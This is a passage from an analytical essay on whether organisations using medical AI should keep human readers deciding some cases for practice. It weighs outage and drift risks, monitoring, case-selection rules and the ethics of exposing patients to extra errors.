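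An AI can also fail while the rest of the hospital works normally, for example because of an attack on its supplier. The American Hospital Association advises hospitals to prepare to lose critical outside services for 30 days or longer. In a 30-day outage, the invented service's readers would decide 8,219 scans, and their practice would prevent about 247 errors. This kind of outage gives the strongest reason to retain cases, because patients still arrive and need scans.

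Practice may also save time. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm at Mayo Clinic that outlines arteries in the head and neck for specialists to correct. When it failed, the specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. In a three-day outage, each of the invented service's readers would have about 27 scans a day, compared with one or two retained cases on a normal day. If practised readers also work faster, the formula above understates the value of practice, but no study described here has measured whether they do.

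### The errors that practice avoids when the AI goes wrong unnoticed

An AI can also begin to give wrong answers while appearing to work normally. People in practice may notice sooner, which adds another benefit:

benefit = yearly chance of a hidden fault × cases the AI decides in the days saved × (faulty AI's error rate − practised error rate) × harm per error

Suppose a hidden fault raises the AI's error rate from 5% to 20%, and practised readers notice it and take over 30 days sooner than unpractised ones would. In those 30 days they decide 8,219 scans with an error rate of 7% instead of 20%, which avoids about 1,068 errors. The practice causes 100 extra errors, and the errors avoided during the three-day outage offset 25 of them. The other 75 are offset if the chance of such a fault is about 7% a year (75 ÷ 1,068), or one every 14 years.

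If repairs then take two weeks, practised readers avoid another 115 errors that unpractised readers would make. That lowers the break-even chance to 6.4%.

Official recalls give a rough idea of how common serious faults are. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 AI devices on the American market had at least one recall. The share of devices still free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. A device's chance of a first recall is therefore about 3.4% in its first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two, and below 1% a year after that. Even if every first-year recall reflected a fault as bad as the invented one, practice would avoid on average about 36 errors from hidden faults and 25 from outages, a total of about 61, which is still well short of 100.

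Recalls are an imperfect measure, and the bias could go either way. Many have nothing to do with accuracy. In a different set of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* links only 10 recalled devices to problems with their output. But a manufacturer won't recall a product because one hospital has changed its equipment or the way it labels scans. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, which covers several sites and manufacturers, suggests that a clinic could change its AI's accuracy by buying a new mammography machine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset the threshold at which it flags a scan because the scans differed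 too much from earlier ones.

The performance of an algorithm already in wide use has also declined. The American health service for military veterans scores millions of patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the same formula to data from 2016 to 2021. Among patients it placed in the top tenth for risk, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimated that the decline produced 18,288 more false positives.

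The decline was much milder than the invented fault. In Kolla and colleagues' yearly figures, the formula classified 89.87% of patients correctly at both the start and the end. False positives rose, but missed cases fell by about the same amount, because fewer patients went into hospital or died in the later period. Most of the change came around the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers found no significant decline from 2016 to 2018. A service that counted only total errors would have missed this decline, although its staff were spending more of their effort on the wrong patients.

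Smaller declines may be common. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time, but warns against reading that figure as the share of clinical tools that will get worse. The chance of a fault as large as the hypothetical one is unknown.

### How people would notice a fault

The 30 days' head start also has little evidence behind it. A service can notice a fault by running the AI on the retained cases, without showing the readers its answers, and counting the disagreements. The invented service's readers decide about 96 retained cases a week. If readers and the AI make their errors independently on a yes-or-no question, they will normally disagree on about 11% of scans, or 11 a week. If the AI's error rate rises to 20%, they will disagree on about 24%, or 23 a week. A supervisor would probably spot that increase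 within a week or two.

This works even if the readers are out of practice. With unpractised readers, who get 10% wrong, disagreements would rise from 14% to 26%, which is almost as easy to see. So a service can get most of the early warning by having people read some scans independently, even if their answers don't decide the cases. A smaller fault is much harder to find. If the AI's error rate rose from 5% to 8%, the service would need about ten weeks of retained cases to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* likewise found that the ability to detect a change in incoming images depended heavily on the number of images.

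Automatic monitoring can also shorten practised readers' head start in finding faults. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies advise hospitals to reconsider each AI's performance at least once a year, and to have robust continuous monitoring before they let any AI work autonomously. The invented service lets the AI decide 95% of its scans with nobody checking, so under that advice it should have continuous monitoring. If the monitoring finds a large fault in three days, practised readers can find it at most three days sooner, not 30.

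Cook and colleagues describe such monitoring at Mayo Clinic, where 17 algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. By counting how often each algorithm ran each week, the team found that two had silently stopped receiving images. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer recognised it. But counting runs doesn't reveal wrong answers. Cook and colleagues say that a person has to notice when an algorithm runs normally but produces a bad result, and that the Mayo staff who review the output often report it.

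### Choosing the number of retained cases

The break-even point shows whether a given quota is worthwhile, but a different quota might be better. Each additional case preserves less skill than the last, so an organisation should add cases only until the next one would cause more errors than it avoids.

To find that point, the service needs to know how a reader's error rate falls with practice. Suppose that a reader who decides n retained cases a year has this error rate without the AI:

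error rate = 7% + 3% × exp(−n/200)

The term exp(−n/200) is 1 when n is zero and shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the error rate is 10% with no practice, 8.1% with 200 cases a year and 7.2% with 500.

Suppose also that each reader expects to decide 333 cases a year during outages, the reader's share of a 12-day outage. With a constant gap of 2 points, one more retained case adds 0.02 errors. The skill it preserves avoids 333 × (3% ÷ 200) × exp(−n/200) errors, or about 0.05 × exp(−n/200). The first retained case therefore avoids about 0.05 errors, more than it adds. The benefit falls to 0.02 at about 183 cases, when exp(−n/200) is 0.4. With 183 cases each, the ten readers add about 37 errors a year and avoid about 60. With 500 each, they add 100 and avoid about 92.

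With a three-day outage, each reader decides 82 cases without the AI. The first retained case avoids about 0.012 errors and adds 0.02, so the best number of retained cases is zero. A retained case adds more errors than it avoids unless each reader expects at least 133 outage cases a year, which takes about five days of outage.

Assuming a constant gap in error rates overstates the benefit of retaining cases. If readers with less practice make more errors during an outage, they also make more errors on the retained cases. A reader who decides 183 cases a year gets 8.2% of them wrong, so the gap is 3.2 points instead of 2. Ten such readers add about 59 errors and still avoid only 60. For a 12-day outage, the best number therefore drops from 183 to about 150 cases per reader. Even then, the whole service avoids a net one to two errors a year, which barely justifies retaining any cases.

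The shape of the curve matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. If the 200 in the formula were 600, so that readers needed three times as much practice for the same improvement, even a 12-day outage would not be enough for any retained case to break even.

Singh and colleagues' model produces a similar rule, in which the firm chooses a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it. In the final period, the firm leaves everything to the AI because it has no future failures to prepare for. By the same logic, a hospital that will close a screening service next year has little reason to keep its readers in practice this year.

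Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reaches a much more demanding conclusion with a formula that Singh and colleagues also use:

share of work needed to keep skill constant = forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × chance that the AI fails + forgetting rate)

As the AI fails less often, people have to do more of the work to keep their skills. With illustrative numbers, Bauer calculates that radiologists need to be engaged in 92% of the work if the AI fails 10% of the time, and software developers in 75% if it fails 30% of the time. If Bauer is right about radiology, the 5% of scans that the invented service reserves for people is far too little to keep its readers at 7%.

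Bauer's result depends on assuming that people learn only when the AI fails. That is plausible for a programmer who approves AI-written code and thinks hard only when it is wrong. But a radiologist who reads a retained scan without seeing the AI's answer gets the same practice whether or not the AI would have been right. Singh and colleagues also tried versions in which people learn something even if the AI never fails, and those fit retained cases better. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, describes his numbers as illustrative, and they shouldn't be used to set a quota.

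### Which inputs matter most

Small changes in some inputs would change the answer, while other inputs hardly matter. The table starts from the quota of 500 cases per reader and changes one input at a time. Each percentage is the yearly chance of a hidden fault at which the service would break even, which is 7% with the original inputs.

| Input | Original value | If it is lower | If it is higher |
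|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 2 points | 1 point: 2.4% | 4 points: 16% |
| Skill lost without practice | 3 points | 1 point: 8.6% | 6 points: 4.7% |
| Days of outage a year | 3 | none: 9.4% | 7 days: 4.0% |
| Error rate of the faulty AI | 20% | 10%: 31% | 30%: 4.0% |
| Days by which practice speeds detection | 30 | 7 days: 30% | 90 days: 2.4% |

The break-even point depends most on the two inputs about hidden faults, which are also among those the service knows least about. If a fault raises the AI's error rate only to 10%, or if practised readers catch it only a week sooner, a fault must occur about every three years for the service to break even.

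The service can measure the accuracy gap now. It can estimate outages from its own records and the ransomware data, though a single long outage could make any estimate badly wrong. The skill that readers lose without practice is much harder to measure. Within the range in the table, however, it has a fairly small effect on the break-even chance, because a three-day outage is too short for skill to make much difference. Skill loss would matter far more in a year with a month-long outage.

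The accuracy gap will probably change the most over time. If a new version of the AI cuts its error rate from 5% to 3%, the retained cases add 200 errors a year instead of 100, and the break-even chance rises from 7% to 16%. An organisation that set its quota for the old system would need to recalculate it.

### Cheaper ways to practise

Comparing retained cases with no practice at all overstates their value. They also have to do better than the cheapest other way to keep people in practice, because only retained cases expose patients to the accuracy gap. For the invented service, the obvious alternative is a practice reading, in which the reader decides on a real scan without seeing the AI's answer, and then the AI's answer takes effect. This takes the same staff time as a retained case and causes no extra errors.

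Suppose practice readings leave readers with an 8% error rate, compared with 7% for retained cases. The skill preserved by retaining cases then prevents only about eight errors in a three-day outage, compared with the 100 errors that retaining them causes. The break-even outage rises from 12 days a year to more than five weeks. Hidden faults add little to the case for retaining cases, because the service can count disagreements on practice readings just as well. If practice readings preserved the same skill as retained cases, no outage would be long enough to justify the errors.

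In the example, letting the readers' answers stand leads to about 100 more errors a year than using the AI alone. If errors are independent, readers and the AI disagree on about 565 of the 5,000 scans a year, and the AI is right on about 332 of those and the reader on about 233. With practice readings, the service could send the 565 scans to another radiologist, and it would make fewer errors than the AI alone if that radiologist was right on more than 59% of them. The service would need a rule for handling disagreements anyway, because a reader who sees a cancer that the AI has missed can't be expected to keep quiet.

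A British breast screening unit, in South Birmingham, has done something similar with the roles reversed. It ran an AI alongside its normal readers for eight months and reviewed the cases where they disagreed (Smith and colleagues, 2024, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*). The AI's decisions had no effect on patients. A unit could keep the same records with the AI deciding and the readers working in the background.

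No study described here has tested whether practice readings preserve as much skill as live decisions, and this comparison depends mainly on the answer. People may concentrate less when their answers don't count. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did as well on old cases as others had done in the clinic, but people may still learn less from such cases. Old cases with known diagnoses have a clear advantage over both retained cases and practice readings, because readers can find out at once whether they were right. An organisation can also choose a set of old cases with far more cancers than readers would meet in ordinary screening.

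Practice readings suit work where a person can make a decision while an answer from another source takes effect, such as reading scans or assessing loan applications. They suit hands-on work less well, because a doctor who performs a colonoscopy without AI as practice can miss a growth in a real patient, and a second examination to check would be unpleasant and expensive. For such procedures, the realistic alternatives are simulators or a second look with the AI switched on before the doctor finishes, and there is a stronger argument for having people keep deciding some cases.

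Retained cases and practice readings don't fully prepare people for an outage, because readers who decide one or two scans a day never practise handling 27 a day without their usual systems. A full rehearsal would test that, but ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* describes a survey in which only a quarter of respondents had run a full simulation of a clinical outage in the past year. Only 14% were confident that their hospitals could operate safely without the main record system for 72 hours, the length of the outage in the example.

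## Which cases and which people cost least to keep

The calculations for the invented screening service used the same accuracy gap, 2 percentage points, for every retained scan. Real gaps differ from case to case, so an organisation can change how much accuracy it loses by choosing which cases to retain. In the invented clinic, the clinician made 1 more error than the AI per 100 easy scans and 6 more per 100 hard ones, so retaining 1,000 easy scans would add 10 errors and retaining 1,000 hard ones would add 60. On some real tasks, though, people do better than the AI on the cases it often gets wrong, and leaving those cases to people doesn't reduce accuracy.

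### How the chest X-ray study divided the cases

Agarwal and colleagues used the data from their chest X-ray experiment to work out who should decide each case. They imagined a system that looks at the AI's probability that a patient has a condition, then sends the case to AI alone, to an unaided radiologist or to an assisted one. The best choice is the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of a missed finding × expected loss + cost of the radiologist's time

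The expected loss is measured in missed findings. A false alarm counts as half a missed finding, the ratio implied by the radiologists' decisions about follow-up. For example, 8 missed findings and 9 false alarms among 100 patients would be a loss of 12.5. Each reading by a radiologist costs $10 with or without the AI's prediction, roughly what the researchers paid per reading. AI alone costs nothing. The researchers did not know what a missed finding costs in dollars, so they solved the problem for a wide range of values. Their main results are for airspace opacity.

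If a missed finding costs $100, a $10 reading pays for itself only if it prevents at least a tenth of a missed finding. Unaided radiologists had a total loss of about 0.124 per patient, so a reading could rarely save that much. When a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI decides almost all the cases. At $10,000, a reading has to prevent only a thousandth of a missed finding. When a missed finding costs enough, people are involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist works unaided.

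For each assumed cost of a missed finding, there is one best way to divide the cases. Plotted together, these divisions form a curve showing the lowest loss achievable for each amount of radiologists' time. At one end, the AI decides every case and radiologists spend no time. At the other, the loss is the lowest that any of these divisions achieves. Having unaided radiologists read every X-ray takes 2.8 minutes per patient and is a poor choice by comparison. Switching from this to the low-loss end of the curve would reduce errors and save $4.90 per patient, which matches the $10 fee on the 49% of cases that would go to the AI.

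In this solution, radiologists mostly work unaided because they are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own readings. A perfect reasoner would do best when shown the prediction, and would share many more cases with the AI once a missed finding cost over $100. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the perfect reasoner would make the same decisions.

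The radiologists take the cases on which the AI is uncertain, because they are more accurate than the AI on these. This gives them unaided practice without reducing accuracy. A hospital would give radiologists these cases even if it did not care about practice, so they are not strictly retained cases, but they reduce the number of retained cases it needs.

The analysis doesn't count the value of practice. If the practice from one reading were worth $10 to the hospital, it would cancel the cost of the radiologist's time. Radiologists should then read every case on which they are at least as accurate as the AI, however little a missed finding costs. If practice were worth more, they should also read some cases on which they are less accurate.

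The researchers calculated the 51% figure from 324 patients and did not test the resulting division of cases on new patients. They also considered one condition at a time, although an X-ray can show several. Radiologists who know they receive only the difficult cases might read them differently.

### Predicting how a division will work

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method that allows for such reactions and tests its predictions in a second experiment. The method needs the AI's probabilities to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be positive. If the AI gives a probability x and decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers also measure V(x), how often people are right when they see the same probability. The AI should decide a case when its chance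 of being right is higher than V(x), and a person should decide the rest.

The method can also predict how people will do when they don't see the AI's probability for each case. If an organisation gives them a group of cases and tells them only that the average probability is 57%, the method predicts that they will be right as often as people who see 57% on a single case. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability, not on how the AI expresses it or which other cases the AI has taken.

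In the first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements from a database built from Wikipedia were true. They saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They were right 62% of the time when the AI's estimate was 50%, and they were more accurate than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%.

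A new group of participants then tried five ways of dividing the work. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best division gave people the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true and showed them that probability. It was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for AI alone. When people took a similar range of statements without seeing the probability for each one, accuracy was 74.7%. An organisation that wants people to practise unaided on such cases would therefore lose almost no accuracy by hiding the AI's answer.

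The next table divides the statements by the AI's probability. The assisted people saw only the average probability for the group. The 60% for AI alone is approximate, calculated from the study's other figures.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Unaided people | Assisted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| 40% to 68% | about 60% | 64% | 64% |
| Above 68% | 81% | 74% | 78% |

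Leaving 1,000 statements from the bottom group to unaided people would add about 150 errors, and leaving them 1,000 from the top group would add about 70. Leaving them 1,000 from the middle group would prevent about 40.

These participants were not professionals and spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. Their answers were only weakly correlated with the AI's after controlling for whether each statement was true. Radiologists and an AI examine the same image, so a scan that is ambiguous to the AI is more likely to be ambiguous to the radiologist too. The chest X-ray experiment still found that radiologists did better than the AI on uncertain cases, but people may not have this advantage in other tasks.

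### Cases on which the AI is uncertain

A rule for choosing which cases people keep deciding must preserve their skills as well as limit the loss of accuracy. If people have to take over, they must handle whatever comes in, mostly ordinary cases. No study described here has tested whether any selection rule preserves the skill they would need, so the arguments below rest on reasoning and invented numbers.

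Accuracy falls least when people keep the cases on which the AI is uncertain. These cases may also exercise judgement well, since few of them are obvious. But someone who reads only uncertain scans gets a distorted idea of how common disease is. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with a disease as in healthy ones. If half of the patients with uncertain scans have the disease, one with the shadow has an 80% chance of having it. If 5% of ordinary patients have the disease, one with the shadow has a 17% chance. When the AI fails, a person who has spent a year on uncertain scans may call back far too many healthy patients.

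Sending readers only the uncertain scans also makes hidden faults harder to find, because a faulty AI can be confident and wrong, and readers would never see those errors. The service would lose much of the early warning it gets from counting disagreements on retained cases.

Mixing in some ordinary scans would reduce both problems. Suppose each of the ten readers in the invented service decides 350 uncertain scans a year and 150 drawn at random from all scans. If readers are as accurate as the AI on the uncertain scans, only the random scans add errors, about 30 a year across the service instead of 100. Nobody knows whether 150 ordinary scans a year would be enough.

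### Low-harm cases

Leaving people the cases in which a mistake does little damage also lowers the cost, though staff time then makes up a larger share of it.

The chest X-ray analysis gives nearly all the low-stakes cases to the AI, because the errors a radiologist would prevent in them aren't worth the $10 that the radiologist's time costs. An organisation that keeps people deciding cases for practice accepts some extra errors, so it would instead want people to take low-stakes cases, where errors do less harm.

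Individual cases where a mistake would do little harm are hard to identify in advance. Misreading a mammogram does little harm if the woman is healthy, but the purpose of the reading is to find out whether she is. A service could pick the scans that the AI scores as lowest-risk, but those would contain almost no cancers, so readers would get little practice at finding them.

Choosing by type of work is easier. A hospital could have radiologists read X-rays of minor wrist injuries and leave emergency chest X-rays to the AI. But wrist X-rays can wait during a long outage, and the radiologists would be out of practice on the urgent chest X-rays that can't. Keeping the low-harm cases for people makes sense only if the skill transfers to the urgent ones, or if people will handle the low-harm cases when the AI is unavailable.

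### Reversible decisions

An organisation could also keep people making decisions that it can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes reversibility from criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure, and argues that irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. The paper also discusses verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, which matters here because people must find an error before they can reverse it.

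Suppose the invented service finds and corrects 80 of its 100 extra errors within days, and each delay does $500 of harm. The total harm is then 80 × $500 + 20 × $10,000, or $240,000, compared with $1 million if it corrects none.

In cancer screening, a false alarm is easier to correct than a missed cancer. If a reader wrongly suspects cancer, further tests will usually clear the woman, though she will have had the worry and the tests. If the reader wrongly clears her, the cancer may grow until her next screening. The service could therefore act on the reader's suspicions at once, but have another radiologist check any all-clear the AI disagrees with before sending it out. That would catch many of the missed cancers, and the remaining errors would mostly be false alarms. Wrong bail decisions are harder to undo, because someone wrongly detained will already have spent days in jail by the time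 the court releases them.

This rule suits fallback better than retaining only uncertain or low-harm cases, because a service can delay acting on almost any scan, so readers can practise on an ordinary mix. But people may take less care if they expect someone to correct them. And if the service corrects every error before it affects a patient, the retained case is much like a practice reading, with the same doubt about how much skill it preserves.

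### People who do better than the AI

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. Giving retained cases to the roughly one in five who did better than the AI would not reduce accuracy on average. In Agarwal and colleagues' separate rankings for each finding, the AI did better than 89% of radiologists at spotting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but better than only 42% at spotting fluid in the lungs. On the same X-ray, a hospital could use the radiologist's answer for fluid and the AI's for atelectasis, while the radiologist practised looking for both.

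Identifying the people who are truly better takes a lot of data. Suppose all ten of the invented service's readers have a true error rate of 7%, and each decides 500 scans. The AI would average 25 errors. A reader would average 35, but has about a 4% chance of making 25 or fewer by luck, so there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the ten will appear to match the AI. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers adjusted for this by moving each radiologist's score towards the group average before comparing it with the AI's.

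Choosing people carefully may not improve accuracy much. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants' early answers and effort helped predict how well they would do with the AI. But dividing the work differently for different people would not have substantially improved accuracy.

Keeping fewer people in practice could avoid more errors. The invented service receives 274 scans a day, which take about 23 hours to read at five minutes each. Three readers could cover a short outage by working nearly eight hours a day each. If only those three had retained cases, 500 each, they would add about 30 errors a year instead of 100, and the break-even point would fall from 12 days of outage a year to under four. With five readers, to allow for illness and holidays, it would be about six days. The break-even point falls because fewer people in practice add fewer errors,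 while the number of scans that arrive during an outage stays the same.

A small group has disadvantages too. Three readers could not keep up that pace through a month-long outage, and some of them might leave. The three would decide only about 29 retained scans a week, compared with 96 for all ten readers, so a hidden fault in the AI would take longer to show up in their disagreements with it.

Choosing the most accurate people would also exclude trainees. They usually have the largest accuracy gap, so their practice lowers accuracy the most, but they also have the most to learn. A service that keeps only its best readers in practice will have nobody to replace them when they retire.

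### What happens as the AI improves

A more accurate AI leaves fewer cases on which people do as well. Among scans where a calibrated AI has at most a two-thirds chance of being right, it will get at least a third wrong. The invented service's AI makes 5,000 errors a year, so at most 15,000 of its 100,000 scans can be that uncertain. The real number would be lower, because the AI also makes some errors when it is confident. If its error rate fell from 5% to 1%, at most 3,000 scans could be that uncertain, which is fewer than the 5,000 the service wants to retain for people.

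In the August 2026 version of the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in mid-2026. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of statements, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. The share of statements that people should decide would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. The advantage of dividing the statements between people and AI in the best way, rather than using AI alone, would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

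Suppose an organisation wants people to decide 20% of these statements for practice. With GPT-4o, it could choose all of them from the range where people are more accurate than the AI, and accuracy would rise. With GPT-5.6 Sol, only 13.9% of statements are in that range, so people would also have to decide another 6.1% on which the AI is more accurate.

The accuracy lost by leaving ordinary cases to people rises much faster. Unaided people were right on 68.9% of statements. On 1,000 randomly chosen statements, they would make about 44 more errors than GPT-4o and about 175 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If they could see the AI's probability, they would make about 8 fewer errors than GPT-4o but about 34 more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

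These figures are predictions, because nobody reran the experiment with the newer model. They assume that people would respond to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol just as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The newer model's score may also be too low, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

As AI becomes more accurate, having people decide cases for practice sacrifices more accuracy, but the practice does not necessarily become more valuable. When a hospital's network goes down and the AI stops working, people have the same number of cases to decide, however accurate the AI is.

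## Who should bear the extra errors

An organisation can reduce the extra errors by choosing which cases people decide, but somebody has to bear any that remain. In the invented screening service, a patient whose scan goes to a human reader has a 7% chance of a wrong result instead of 5%, while the benefit goes mostly to patients whose scans arrive when the AI is down. The same patient would be in both groups only by coincidence.

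Nobody can tell beforehand which patients the policy will harm. The service expects about 100 extra errors a year among its 5,000 retained scans, so every patient whose scan is retained bears extra risk, usually without knowing that the service had a more accurate option.

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for much longer, because residents (doctors in training) learn by treating patients whom a more experienced doctor would often treat better. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covers ten studies that compared residents at different stages of training. In six of them, patients of the more senior residents had better outcomes or were more satisfied.

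### Asking for consent

On one view, a service may keep a scan for a person to decide only if the patient agrees. The patient faces a higher risk of error than with AI alone, and the service accepts that risk for the sake of other patients. Exposing someone to a risk for others' benefit without asking them treats them as a mere instrument.

Le Morvan and Stock (2005), in *Medical learning curves and the Kantian ideal*, made a similar argument about trainees. Immanuel Kant held that we should always treat people as ends in themselves and never only as means. Doctors can acquire some skills only by practising on living patients, and they perform worse while they are learning. Le Morvan and Stock argued that some patients therefore serve only as a means to a doctor's learning. They considered several ways to reconcile this with Kant's principle, rejected each, and concluded that the principle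 is inconsistent with the reality of medicine.

One reply is that the trainee also wants the patient to get well, so the patient is not only a means. According to Ives (2007), in *Kant, curves and medical learning practice*, Le Morvan and Stock gave good reasons to think this defence holds for the trainee but not for the supervising doctor. The same distinction applies to retained cases. The reader is trying to get the scan right for the patient, but the manager, knowing that the AI was more accurate, sent it to the reader for the sake of practice.

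Two published replies defend Kant's principle more directly. Brecher, in *Why the Kantian ideal survives medical learning curves; and why it matters*, argues that Kant was concerned with the rules a rational person would accept, rather than with individual choice. On his view, anyone who rationally chooses to be a patient has to accept the conditions that make medicine possible, including that doctors learn on the job. Ives argues that Le Morvan and Stock considered one of Kant's formulas in isolation and read the idea of what is necessary for the patient too narrowly. He also sees no conflict with the principle as long as the clinicians are competent.

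Brecher's argument suits trainees better than it suits retained cases. Medicine cannot continue without new doctors, but a screening service could do without retained cases for as long as its AI worked. Its readers might also maintain their skills in other ways, such as practice readings, in which the AI's answer takes effect. If practice readings preserve skill as well as live decisions do, retained cases are unnecessary and Le Morvan and Stock's objection applies in full. Ives's point about competence applies more easily to retained cases, since a few years earlier a reader who gets 7% of scans wrong may have been as good as anyone available.

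Critics can object that the consent requirement would forbid too much. A hospital that sends its best radiologist to teach for a day gives that day's patients slightly worse readings, without their consent, so that future patients benefit. Brenna and Das, in *Imperfect by design*, openly accept this kind of trade-off in surgery, arguing that keeping skilled surgeons available to society fits doctors' obligations better than an unreserved duty to give each patient the best possible care.

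Defenders of consent can answer that some patients must go without a radiologist because radiologists cannot read every scan, whereas the AI could read the retained scan with almost no extra resources and the service deliberately withholds its answer. *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, a paper on harm in medical treatment, makes a similar distinction. It treats harm as compatible with Kant's ethics if the patient takes part in the decision, but not if the hospital sacrifices the patient solely for its own efficiency or the greater good.

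Consent would be workable if enough people agreed. If one patient in five said yes, the service would have to ask 25,000 patients in order to keep 5,000 scans for radiologists. It would have to tell them both error rates, because a patient who hears only that an experienced radiologist will read the scan may take that as good news. Hospitals don't always make this kind of disclosure about trainees. Relias Media's *Was Resident Involved in Surgery?* reports that some patients never learn that a resident took part in their operation.

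Some people would choose a human decision for their own reasons. In 2022 the White House proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative where appropriate. If 5% of the screening service's patients opted out, their scans would give the readers all the practice the service wants, and nobody would bear a risk they had not chosen. The service would then not need any retained cases.

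### Drawing lots

A service that finds consent impractical might argue that the burden is fair because everyone gains from the fallback and chance alone decides whose scans go to readers. For this argument to hold, the policy must lower every patient's total risk of error, counting both the chance that a reader decides their scan and the chance that the AI is down when it arrives. Every patient must also have the same chance of having their scan go to a reader. If both conditions are met, anyone choosing before the draw would choose the policy, and patients whose scans are drawn have no complaint, because the rule was in their interest when the service adopted it.

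This argument depends on what people would agree to, not what they have agreed to. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent*, discusses an unconscious patient whom doctors may perhaps treat because she would surely have agreed if awake. Her case is easier to justify because the treatment is for her own good and, unlike the screening service's patients, she cannot be asked.

Even as a claim about what people would agree to, the argument fails when practice causes more errors than it prevents. If the service chooses its retained scans at random, the 100 extra errors a year become an equal added risk for every patient. With three days of outage a year, practice prevents only about 25 errors, so each patient's risk of an error rises by about 75 in 100,000, unless practice also catches enough hidden faults to make up the difference. Patients would have no reason to accept that added risk, even if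 they shared it equally.

In a year with a 30-day outage, retaining cases for practice would avoid about 247 errors, and every patient could expect in advance to benefit. But the service also has to show that no other policy would serve patients better. If practice readings kept readers at an 8% error rate, retained cases would avoid only about 82 more errors than practice readings during the outage, while still causing 100. A patient choosing in advance would then prefer practice readings.

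Timing can also leave patients bearing the extra risk without getting the benefit. When a service has just adopted an AI, its readers are still skilled from their earlier work and would be in practice for an outage that year with or without retained cases. Patients scanned that year carry the extra risk, while most of the benefit goes to patients in later years. A patient who moves away before then gets no benefit.

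A more serious objection is that the service could knowingly give a particular patient the answer that is more likely to be wrong. Suppose it runs the AI on the retained scans without showing readers its answers, as it must to measure the accuracy gap. The reader and the AI will disagree on about 565 scans a year, and the AI will be right on about 59% of those. If the service lets the reader's answer stand on those scans, it is doing more than imposing a small risk on an unknown patient, and the fairness of the draw that selected the scans is a weak justification to offer the patients affected.

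The service could wait to look at the AI's answers until the reader's decision has taken effect, but it would then be keeping the lottery fair by choosing not to know when the two disagree. Sending disagreements to another radiologist would be better, though it would remove much of the difference between retained cases and practice readings.

### Which patients trainees treat

The lottery argument also depends on the draw being random. Experience with trainees suggests that, without a deliberate system, people with less money or power bear more of the burden.

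Vinekar, Qasba and colleagues (2024) surveyed the directors of American training programmes for *Segregation by Payer in Obstetrics and Gynecology Residency Ambulatory Care Sites*. Of the 186 who answered the question, 127 (68%) said that residents were more likely than senior doctors to see patients on public insurance. Among residents whose answers described such a separation, 49% also reported a racial or ethnic difference between the two groups of patients, compared with 9% of other residents.

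The survey is weaker evidence that these patients got worse care. Where the separation existed, 17% of residents thought they gave worse care than senior doctors, compared with 3% elsewhere. But 10% thought they gave better care, compared with 6% elsewhere. These are opinions, and the researchers did not measure patients' health.

Changoor, Ortega and colleagues (2015), in *Racial disparities in surgical outcomes*, analysed 196,770 gallbladder, appendix and hernia operations from 2005 to 2010. Senior residents took part in 49% of the operations on Black patients and 36% of those on white patients. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of a major complication were 1.13 times as high when senior residents took part as when senior surgeons operated alone. Junior residents were also more likely to operate on Black patients but did not have significantly worse results.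 Senior residents may have taken harder cases in ways the records missed, so the study can't prove that their involvement caused the extra complications.

The pattern may be weakening. Doctors interviewed for *Trainee Autonomy and Supervision in the Modern Clinical Learning Environment* said that trainees used to have the most freedom with patients who had little support, and that newer senior doctors are now more involved in those patients' care. Privileged patients and patients who were doctors themselves received joint care from the whole team.

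Surgeons also limit the harm by choosing which operations trainees do. In *Why Not This Case?*, Tsui, Kunac and colleagues (2024) examined 618,578 operations at US veterans' hospitals. Residents operated without the supervising surgeon scrubbed in for only 6% of them. These operations were simpler on average, scoring 10.4 on a measure of complexity against more than 14 for the rest. Carefully selecting the cases people keep deciding also reduces the burden of extra errors.

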